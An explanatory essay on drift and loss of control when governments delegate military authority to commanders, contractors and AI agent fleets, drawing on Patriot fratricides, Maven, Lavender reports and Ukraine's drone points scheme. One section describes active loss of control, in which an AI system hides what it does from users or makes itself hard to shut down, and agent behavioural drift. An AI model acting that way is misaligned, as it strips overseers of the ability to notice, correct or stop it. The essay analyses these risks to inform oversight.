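# Loss of control over delegated military AI systems and contractor-operated agent fleets

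## What is delegated, to whom, and what counts as drift

In military use, delegation means giving a person or machine authority to act within stated limits. Armed forces have always delegated, since no ministry can direct every patrol. They now also delegate to private contractors, drones, software that suggests targets, and AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. One operator may run many agents together, in vehicles or in software, as an agent fleet. The government remains answerable for everything done under the authority it delegates, although other people, including some company employees, turn its limits into instructions that a machine can follow.

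A chain of delegation can fail through drift, a growing gap between what the government permitted and what a delegated system or its operators do. It can also fail through loss of control, when the government can no longer notice, correct or stop what others do under its authority. Either can happen without the other, and telling them apart requires knowing who delegated what to whom.

### The chain

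The authorising body is the government, ministry or command in whose name a system may act, and it sets the original limits. Commanders come below it, followed by firms, which have different roles. One example is the Maven Smart System, targeting software that Palantir supplies to the US military. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven incorporated Anthropic's Claude model in late 2024, well before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use. Commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Anthropic was the vendor, the firm that makes the model. Palantir was the integrator, the firm that builds the model into a military system. The command staff were the operator, who runs the system, though a contractor's employees can also fill that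 role.

In a hypothetical example, a brigade commander has 40 unarmed reconnaissance drones for 30 days, and a contractor operates them. An order confines the drones to a box on the map around a river crossing. They receive 200 taskings a day, each an instruction to look at one place at one time. Normally, 2 percent of the taskings fall outside the order, for reasons such as wind or a mistyped coordinate.

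| Link | What it hands on | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising body | Mission, area, dates, rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force) | A defence ministry permits 30 days of reconnaissance inside the box |
| Commander | An order to a named unit | The brigade commander orders a watch on the crossing |
| Operator | Individual taskings | The contractor's staff send 200 taskings a day |
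| Integrator | Software settings: map boundaries, data feeds, lost-link behaviour (what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator) | A software firm loads the box into the flight software |
| Vendor | A trained model and terms of use | Another firm supplies the model that plans routes and labels images |
| Machine | Actions, and sometimes tasks for other agents | Each drone flies about five taskings a day |

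The integrator and the vendor are unusual entries in this list because neither has authority to conduct a military operation, and both may have finished their work years before the mission. Yet the brigade commander's order reaches the drone only through the integrator's settings and the vendor's model. If nobody wrote a limit into the software, the contractor's staff must still obey it, but it does not constrain the drone.

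AI agents can also extend the chain of delegation themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes in its definition of an AI agent the ability to delegate tasks to other agents. When an agent does this, software writes the last orders in the chain, and a person may never read them.

### Drift, defined with sets

Write A0 for the set of actions that the authorising body permits. An action in this sense has a place, a time, an object and a means. Photographing the bridge at noon on day 12 and photographing it at noon on day 31 are therefore different actions, and only the earlier one lies inside the ministry's 30 days. The commander receives A0 and issues an order that permits a set A1, the contractor turns A1 into A2, and so on down to An, the set that the machine's settings and taskings allow. Nobody can pass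 on authority that they do not hold, so each set should lie inside the one before it:

A0 ⊇ A1 ⊇ A2 ⊇ … ⊇ An

Let B be the set of actions that the machines and their operators carry out. An out-of-scope action is one that is in B but not in A0, and it can arise in two different ways.

One is a breach, in which a delegate breaks the order it received. For example, the brigade's order specifies the box and the flight software stores it correctly, but a drone flies outside it to photograph a village. Here B contains an action outside An.

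The other is a widening of what the orders permit. Every link in the chain obeys its order, so B stays inside An, but somewhere along the way the orders have come to allow things that the ministry never permitted. An inquiry that looks for an operator at fault will therefore not find one.

The size of the problem in a period t is the share of actions that fall outside the original permission:

d(t) = (number of actions in B during t that lie outside A0) ÷ (number of actions in B during t)

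Drift means that d rises over time. In the invented fleet, d starts at 2 percent, which is 4 taskings a day, or 120 out of 6,000 in 30 days. If d stays at 2 percent, the fleet has a constant error rate but is not drifting.

Now suppose that on day 10 the brigade staff redraw the box to include a road junction that interests them. From then on, 30 of the 200 daily taskings go to the junction, and the usual 4 still stray outside both boxes. A checker who compares the flight records only with the latest order will find 4 strays in 200, the same 2 percent as before, and report no problem, even though 34 of the 200 taskings, or 17 percent, fall outside the box in the ministry's order.

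An investigator can use the chain of sets to find the fault. If An reaches outside A0, at least one link must have passed on more than it received, because An would lie inside A0 if each set were contained in the one before it. Comparing each order with the one directly above it shows which link did so. But a link can also overstep without any action falling outside A0. For example, a commander may exceed the ministry's limits and a cautious contractor may then cut the order back, or a drone may break a contractor's stricter rule while staying within A0.

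Real permissions are less precise than a box on a map. US policy requires that weapon systems allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a government white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Two honest officers can disagree about what is appropriate without either having drifted by a standard they both accept. A0 can also change lawfully. If the ministry extends the mission to 45 days, a photograph taken on day 31 is in scope, so one has to judge each action against the permission in force when it happened.

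### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have no standard vocabulary for loss of control, but its own definitions are the usual starting point. It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* words the last condition more strictly, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

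The 2025 edition separates active from passive loss of control. In the active form, the system undermines control, for instance by hiding what it is doing from its users or making itself hard to shut down. In the passive form, people stop exercising control. They may hand over decisions that are too fast, too complex or too opaque for anyone to oversee properly, or they may simply trust the system, with nobody requiring them to check it. Competition makes this worse because a government in a race may delegate more than it otherwise would.

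Most of the research concerns active loss of control. The 2026 edition leaves the passive form to a footnote and a neighbouring chapter, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains such a focus by noting that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. That is a fair ranking by severity, but passive loss of control may well be more likely in a military setting, because it can result from a high operational tempo and staff who trust the system, even if the system has no remarkable ability.

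A strike on a girls' school during the war with Iran shows what this might look like. US policy required people to select all targets, and Admiral Charles Cooper of US Central Command said that AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. The school building had once been part of an adjacent military base, but was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. The evidence is stronger for the outdated record than for the role of speed. Planners have struck wrong buildings because of old data without any AI, and the preliminary findings do not establish that a slower process would have caught this error. They do show that requiring a person to select each target does not ensure that a person checks it.

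The phrase "outside anyone's control" is too strict a test for delegated systems. Suppose the invented fleet responds promptly to the contractor's staff, but the ministry can neither see the flight records nor recall the drones. The ministry has lost control, but the case does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* because the contractor still controls the fleet. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes closer to this case because it focuses on what humans can no longer do rather than on what the AI can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also comes closer because it refers to humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model. A ministry must also be able to notice what the system is doing, because it cannot correct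 what it has not seen.

When the definition is tied to the authorising body, drift and loss of control can each occur without the other. If a ministry spots the redrawn box on day 11 and makes the brigade restore it, there has been drift, but the ministry has kept control. A ministry that cannot recall the fleet has lost control even if every photograph comes from inside the box.

How much damage a loss of control causes depends on how the system is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights three factors: the importance of the processes the system touches, the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions to take specific actions. Commanders, contractors and integrators decide all three when they delegate.

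### Who selects the target

US policy sorts weapons by what the human operator does and pays no attention to how sophisticated the machine is. The categories come from Directive 3000.09, which also lays down a review procedure, and the Congressional Research Service summarises them as follows:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The human is "in the loop". Some guided missiles belong here even though they steer themselves after launch, because a person picked the target.
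- A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. The human is "on the loop".
- An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets with no further intervention. The human is "out of the loop".

The directive bans none of these, and there is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the hypothetical fleet, even if an artillery battery fires an hour later based on a drone's photograph.

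Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object to the categories for a different reason in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a thing that flies, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to whole groups of drones. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs on a server.

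The proposal would close a gap, but its terms would not cover a system that leaves the final choice to a person. Maven currently works that way. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes computer-vision models that mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. A user selects one, looks at nearby strike assets and compares options by measures such as time to strike. The user is in the loop, but the software selects what they see, and they have no easy way to know if it leaves out a better option.

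Keeping people in the loop is also labor-intensive. By CSIS's count, a single strike by one small Ukrainian or Russian attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war. An army that wants thousands of drones in the air has a strong reason to move its operators from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

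### How much the Pentagon has delegated

The largest numbers come from office work. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, which it planned to open to more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). At the end of June, the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the portal had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). By late September, it had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). Defense One's Google-sponsored page, *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, claims more than half a million agents since the launch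 of Google's agent-building tool. Google has a commercial interest in that figure, which does not show how many of those agents are still in use.

Most of these agents have nothing to do with weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* describes assistants that staff can build without programming, for unclassified tasks such as summarising action items and drafting award submissions. They matter because so many people can now create one. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

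Agents have also moved closer to combat. In June 2026 the Pentagon (also called the Department of War) launched Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands and the firms Palantir and Lumbra. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department, which is the buyer, says in its press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously.

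Army Cyber Command is building what its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, calls an agent workforce, to both defend and attack networks. In October he said that all of its work still had a human in the loop. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that he also said his headquarters decides "daily and weekly" what the agents may do on their own. In the notation above, the headquarters is enlarging An every few days. This is ordinary delegation as long as someone compares the result with A0.

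The biggest change is still being planned. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. He gave a team called Project Agincourt one year to build it. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's schedule of 30 November, which sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial operating capability (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will add its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

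Congress has not yet passed the legislation needed for a new unified command. If it does not, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, also want to delegate authority further down than it is now. In a 19 October letter described by MeriTalk, they proposed moving purchasing decisions and money closer to frontline units and letting each combatant commander choose their own mix of autonomous systems instead of taking a standard set.

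## How authority reaches field commanders and widens in their hands

A plan to move decisions closer to frontline units, like the one Project Agincourt's leaders have proposed, works only if the government's limits move down with the decisions. Somebody at every level rewrites the documents that set those limits for the people or machines below. Commanders then work under the rewritten limits for months, often under pressure, and can come to allow more without anyone above them agreeing to it.

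### From a statute to a software setting

The authority to bring down a drone over a military base in the United States starts with Congress, which lets the defense secretary act against drones that threaten certain facilities and assets (section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code). In December 2025 Secretary Hegseth signed a policy memorandum that replaced about ten older ones. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* (C-UAS stands for counter-unmanned aircraft systems) describes the memorandum as a culture shift that gives commanders on the ground discretion to defend their airspace. Smith (2026), in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*, traces the authority from the secretary through the service secretaries and service chiefs to the commander of each installation. The guidance extended the authority past the installation's boundary,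 where it had previously stopped, and lets contractors take part. The secretary made these changes openly and had the authority to make them.

The next document contains the rules on force, which are the rules of engagement abroad and, for US forces at home, a domestic counterpart. The rules use broad terms like "hostile intent" and leave the person on the spot to judge what counts. A subordinate commander can generally tighten them but needs approval from above to loosen them. This document tends to drop the reasons behind a limit, so an officer who meets a case the drafters did not foresee has only the wording as a guide.

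A mission order then names a unit, a task, an area and a time. It adds priorities, such as protecting the fuel depot before the car park, and leaves out whatever the staff think this unit will not need.

Finally, a technician turns the order into settings. Because a counter-drone system cannot measure hostile intent, the settings rely on an aircraft's speed, heading and altitude, and on whether it answers an identification signal. The system alerts the operator when its classifier's confidence score passes a set threshold. These criteria stand in for the judgement the rules require, and the system treats anything that meets them as a threat, including friendly aircraft.

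That happened on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found that the criteria in Patriot's computer for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The descending Tornado met those criteria and also failed to answer the identification signal. The rules of engagement allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.

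The rule made sense on its own because a crew under missile attack must be able to defend itself. The criteria also made sense, because missing one type of missile could get the crew killed. Together they let the crew fire on an ally, which nobody in London or Washington had intended.

Ten days later another Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By then, crews were keeping their launchers on standby to prevent such accidents. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready so that the crew could fire if necessary. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready.

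The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It also blamed poor identification equipment and weak links between units. The panel added that, with 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot units, friendly aircraft came into a battery's view millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

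### Mission command needs a delegate who understands the purpose

Written orders cannot cover every situation, so armies use mission command, in which a superior states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates choose the method. Prussian officers developed the idea in the nineteenth century, when orders from headquarters were often out of date on arrival, and the US and British armies later adopted it as doctrine. If the plan stops making sense, subordinates should do what their superior would want, within set limits.

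Suppose the brigade commander with the 40 reconnaissance drones wants early warning of an enemy crossing, but the order is only to photograph the bridge every ten minutes. Fog then hides the bridge. A lieutenant who knows the purpose would move some drones to the approach road, which is also inside the box. A machine that has only the instruction would keep photographing the fog and would still be following the order.

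Telling the machine the purpose may not be enough. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to put safety ahead of speed, as its owner wants. Human subordinates absorb distal reasons through training and years in an organisation, and a manager can check their understanding by talking to them. An AI agent has no such history, and a conversation may not change how it later behaves. Officers ask subordinates to explain a plan back to them before an operation. An agent can also give a fluent explanation, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent will do.

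Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, tell them the intent behind an operation, and let them act when they lose contact. His evidence is a hobby project in his basement, where dozens of agents look for underpriced computer hardware. He admits that this does not carry over to combat, and he would keep the first military trials away from lethal force. His stronger argument is that a force whose agents stop whenever they lose contact has centralised its decisions, intentionally or not.

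The Pentagon is already buying software for this purpose. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for systems that let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language by stating effects, constraints and priorities. Davidovic (2026) objects in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that such a system takes over initiative and interpretation, which used to belong to the commander and staff. For example, if someone orders an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector, the agent decides what this requires, divides it into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears. A person may still approve the final strike, but only after the agent has decided what information to seek and how to interpret it.

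Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justify using such agents to fuse data and manage battles where lives are at stake. Her account of where judgement moves is persuasive, but she does not show that the results are worse. Human staffs also filter what a commander sees, and they make mistakes. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have fielded such agents, so there is little field evidence on either side.

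### Soldiers who may shirk, and machines with no career

Mission command relies on trust. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver examined what happens when trust is not enough. He applied principal-agent theory, which economists use to study employers and employees, to civilian governments and their armed forces. The civilians are the principal, who wants something done, and the military is the agent, who knows more about the task. The agent can "work", meaning do what the civilians would want if they saw everything, or "shirk", meaning do something else. Even a general who fights energetically is shirking if the civilians would not want that campaign fought if they saw everything.

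In its simplest form, the theory predicts that an agent will shirk when

b > p × c

where b is what the agent gains by shirking, p is the chance that the principal catches and punishes it, and c is the cost of the punishment. Suppose the brigade staff would like photographs of a road junction outside the box, and the ministry has a 1 in 50 chance of noticing if they redraw it. Even a punishment ten times as costly as the photographs are valuable would not deter them, because 10 ÷ 50 is only 0.2. The ministry could inspect more, but inspections cost money and slow the unit down. Feaver therefore also considers cheaper methods, such as careful selection of officers and "fire alarms", his term for journalists and other outsiders who report trouble.

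The theory fits machines only in part. Testing corresponds to selection, and software can be monitored more closely than soldiers because it can log every action it takes. But punishment has no obvious counterpart, since an agent, as Nichols puts it, "has no career to end". Rewards during training resemble incentives, but the vendor's engineers apply them long before the commander gives an order. Baum and colleagues also reject the assumption that an AI agent pursues its own interests against its principal's. They would replace it with misalignment and behavioural drift, in which the agent's dispositions differ from what the principal specified without any motive to cheat.

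A thousand agents that run on one model can all make the same mistake in the same hour, which a thousand soldiers rarely do. Nichols notes that copying also has an advantage, because engineers who find the flaw can correct every copy at once.

Feaver's account still applies to the people around the machine. Officers choose its settings, approve its suggestions and decide how much checking is enough. They have careers, deadlines and superiors who want results, and contractors have their own incentives.

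### How approval becomes routine

A person who reviews a machine's suggestions all day normally finds that most are good. An officer in the invented fleet who reviews 200 taskings a day sees 4 bad ones. After a few weeks, the officer has good reason to expect the next tasking to be fine and may stop looking closely. If that happens, the machine makes decisions that the ministry meant a person to make.

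*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes this change using five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, software gathers data and a person decides. At the middle level, the software carries out limited tasks under a person's supervision, and the danger is that the supervisor starts to watch passively. Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when people disengage, and that more autonomy does not by itself increase it. The scheme is a useful description but includes no measurements.

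Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. An introductory course could therefore make an officer more likely to rely too much on AI, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

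Colin Holbrook and colleagues published another test later that year, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw images in a simulated drone mission, classified each target as an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their decision most of the times it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

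Neither experiment put trained crews under real threat, and soldiers might do better or worse. Holbrook's test was also severe because the advice was random. In the field, an operator who disagrees with a machine that is right 95 percent of the time should usually defer to it, and the hard part is recognising the other 5 percent of cases. But the findings match what the Defense Science Board reported about Patriot crews, who had far more training than the volunteers and much more at stake.

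### Lower thresholds and lasting exceptions

A commander can also widen authority by lowering a model's confidence threshold. Suppose the fleet is ordered to report military vehicles, and its image model classifies 1,000 vehicles a day, 100 of them military. At a threshold of 0.9, the model reports 60 of the military vehicles and 9 civilian ones. The brigade wants to miss fewer military vehicles, so it lowers the threshold to 0.7, and the model then reports 85 military vehicles and 90 civilian ones.

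| Threshold | Military vehicles reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Share of reports that are wrong | Time per report for an analyst with one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 9 | 13% | 52 seconds |
| 0.7 | 85 | 90 | 51% | 21 seconds |

The wording of the order has not changed, but "military vehicle" now has a looser meaning in practice. The analyst also has less than half as long to catch each error, and errors have become ten times as common.

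In April 2024, +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous, told him that Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred, found the system about 90 percent accurate, and approved its wide use about two weeks into the war. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. One officer said the number of targets changed all the time because it depended on how strictly one defined a Hamas operative. Another said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

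The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently under international law and the military's own directives.

In both accounts, software organised the information and a person approved the target, but the accounts differ on how much that person did. The officers spoke from experience and gave consistent details, but nobody has published logs that would settle the matter. The evidence does not establish that the 20 seconds was the practice of the whole army.

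Abraham's sources also said that before the war, the army applied the category of "human target", someone it could bomb at home despite civilians nearby, only to senior enemy commanders. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they said, it extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. If the report is right, the army's leadership, not disobedient field commanders, widened the category.

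Exceptions can also last because nobody ends them. Suppose the brigade gets permission to watch the road junction on day 10 only, which allows 30 taskings. The technician redraws the box in the software and forgets to restore it. By the end of day 30, the fleet has flown 630 taskings to the junction. Every operator has obeyed the settings, and new staff who arrive on day 20 assume the junction was always part of the mission.

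### When units follow the rewards

Ukraine's points scheme for drone units lets the government steer its troops without issuing orders. Since August 2024, units have submitted videos of their strikes to an office in Kyiv, where reviewers award points that the units can spend on equipment in an online shop, the Brave1 Market. The cabinet agrees on the point values, according to *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, and each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). The values below come from Barker's *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025). The right-hand column shows how many basic attack drones each value would buy at the June 2025 price of 1.3 points.

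| Result | Points, autumn 2025 | Basic attack drones this buys |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 | 6 |
| Soldier killed | 12 | 9 |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 | 12 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 | 19 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | 92 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | 15 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 31 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 | 54 |

Two months earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had reported that a tank was worth only 8 points. The government has since classified the values, so outsiders cannot resolve the difference.

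The scheme lets successful units grow by earning more drones, and what counts as success depends on how many points each target is worth. The commander of the Achilles drone regiment told Barker that killing or gravely wounding one infantryman takes at least two attack drones, which cost 2.6 points. A kill earns 12 points. Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped devise the scheme and is now defence minister, said in The Independent, "The more infantry you kill, the more drones you get".

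The government has changed that list often. Killing an infantryman earned 2 points at first, 6 from October 2024 and later 12. Barker dates the last increase to May 2025, while Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, dates it to September. Barker also mentions a strike that July on two soldiers, worth up to 24 points, which fits the earlier date. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that it added sniper operations, mobile fire groups and army aviation in 2026. On 4 December it began giving air-defence units five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone as for a propeller-driven one.

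Fedorov claims that units respond to these changes. He said in April 2025 that raising the reward for killing infantry from 2 points to 6 had doubled the number killed within a month (Euromaidan Press, *Politico: Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*). This is weak evidence that the higher reward caused the increase. He was promoting his own programme, there was no comparison group, and Russia was sending forward more small groups of infantry, which gave drone crews more people to hit.

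When the government raises the point value of a target and units attack more of them, they are doing what it asked, so this is not drift either. It would be a problem if a crew left a target that its commander needed hit for one worth more points. Drone commanders deny that this happens and say that orders come first. One pilot told Barker that his team burned a log raft, which earned no points, after another unit had hit the vehicle towing it. But the same soldiers described arguments over who had hit a vehicle first, and others complained that valuable equipment was worth no points. These are anecdotes from units that spoke to reporters, and there is no public comparison of the orders crews received with the targets they chose.

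The scheme could strengthen or weaken compliance with the law of war. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that it can support compliance, partly because units must submit recorded evidence and obtain vetted equipment through official channels. The scheme also rewards capturing a soldier ten times as much as killing one, which gives crews a reason to accept surrenders. But it rewards strikes that use AI guidance too, which encourages soldiers to delegate more to machines.

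### How much to delegate

Supporters of more delegation argue first that an enemy who can jam a drone's radio can make it useless unless it can act alone. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, accepts this as the strongest military argument for autonomy. Supporters also argue that people can be too slow, since missiles can arrive before a staff can confer and a headquarters receives more sensor data than people can read. People in control have also made disastrous mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's combat system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

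In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told the officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat slow decisions as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). According to Executive Gov, the memo requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. The memo also says approvers should reuse clearances granted elsewhere in the government and issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. Hegseth also wants shorter safety and legal reviews.

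The 5 November corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal help, and now routes completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

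According to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. It therefore does not expand a commander's permission to shoot, but it does change the incentives of officials who might refuse a request. On Feaver's account, Hegseth has made refusal harder. This is reasonable if officials have been refusing safe systems out of caution, as he believes. It also means that an official with a real doubt has more work to do than one who approves the request. Interim approvals are sensible too, provided that someone checks whether they have expired.

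The case for less delegation uses many of the same facts. Nobody can recall a drone while its link is cut, and a crew with seconds to decide is likely to accept whatever the machine suggests. ARI adds that models trained in one environment can be confidently wrong in another. It proposes a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defence. Five seconds would prevent the fastest rubber-stamping, but the Patriot crew had about a minute and still killed two allies. More time helps only if the person also has independent information and is free to refuse.

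Both sides are more convincing about some tasks than others. When shooting at incoming missiles over empty sea, there are few ways to hit the wrong object and no time for discussion. When choosing people to target from a database, a wrong entry looks just like a right one, and there is usually time to check it. The argument from speed is weak in the second case because a commander who skips the check has often set the pace.

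### Command responsibility when the delegate is a machine

Military law makes commanders answerable for their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court, but its law-of-war manual recognises command responsibility.

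The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that a subordinate committed a crime. A machine cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind, and there is nobody to punish afterwards. A prosecutor would therefore usually have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal. That is straightforward if the commander deliberately sent a drone against civilians, but much harder if the commander carelessly accepted a low threshold, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. National military law can cover some of these cases with offences such as dereliction of duty, which carry lighter penalties than war crimes.

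A known error rate makes it harder to judge what a commander knew. A commander who learns that 10 percent of the names on a target list are wrong does not know which ones, but does know that striking the whole list will hit people who do not belong on it. International law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A commander who knew the error rate and faced no urgency would struggle to argue that a 20-second check was all that was feasible.

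States at the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines, but did not settle which human should bear it. Baum and colleagues propose a moral standard under which whoever had the chance to set the agent's limits in advance must answer for what it does, whether or not they were at fault. Nichols, writing from inside the military, similarly says that commanders must take responsibility for the risk so that nobody can use their agents' actions as an excuse. Neither standard would justify a criminal conviction, which normally requires personal fault.

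Both also require that the commander had a real chance to set the limits. The Patriot crew did not write the criteria that classified the Tornado as a missile. A brigade commander may never learn that a technician changed a threshold, or may lack access to the vendor's model. Nichols would give each unit a certifying officer and a lawyer who shapes the agents' authority before a mission begins, and would require the unit to keep its model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions. These records would let an investigator see who widened the permission and whether the commander knew.

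## What a contract lets a government control

The records that show who widened a permission are often stored on a company's servers. The contract determines whether a government can read them and whether its commanders can tell the company's staff what to do. Unlike a soldier, who commits an offence by ignoring a lawful order, a company that ignores an officer's request has done nothing wrong unless it promised to do what the officer asked.

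### Who sees the data and who gives the orders

A ministry that wants the 40 reconnaissance drones can buy them and hire a company to fly them, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated. It can also pay only for the photographs and have the company use its own drones, which makes the fleet contractor-owned and contractor-operated. Boeing and Insitu flew ScanEagle drones for the US Marines in Iraq this way from 2004, for a fee. With software as a service, a vendor runs and updates a program and sells access to it. The ministry can also hire one integrator, which then hires the other companies as subcontractors.

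| Arrangement | Who sees the records first | Who can give orders | What the ministry can do by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, contractor-operated | The ministry, if it also owns the ground stations and storage | The company's managers direct the crews | Take the drones back and give them to another operator |
| Contractor-owned, contractor-operated | The company, which passes on what it has promised | The company's managers | Refuse the product or end the contract |
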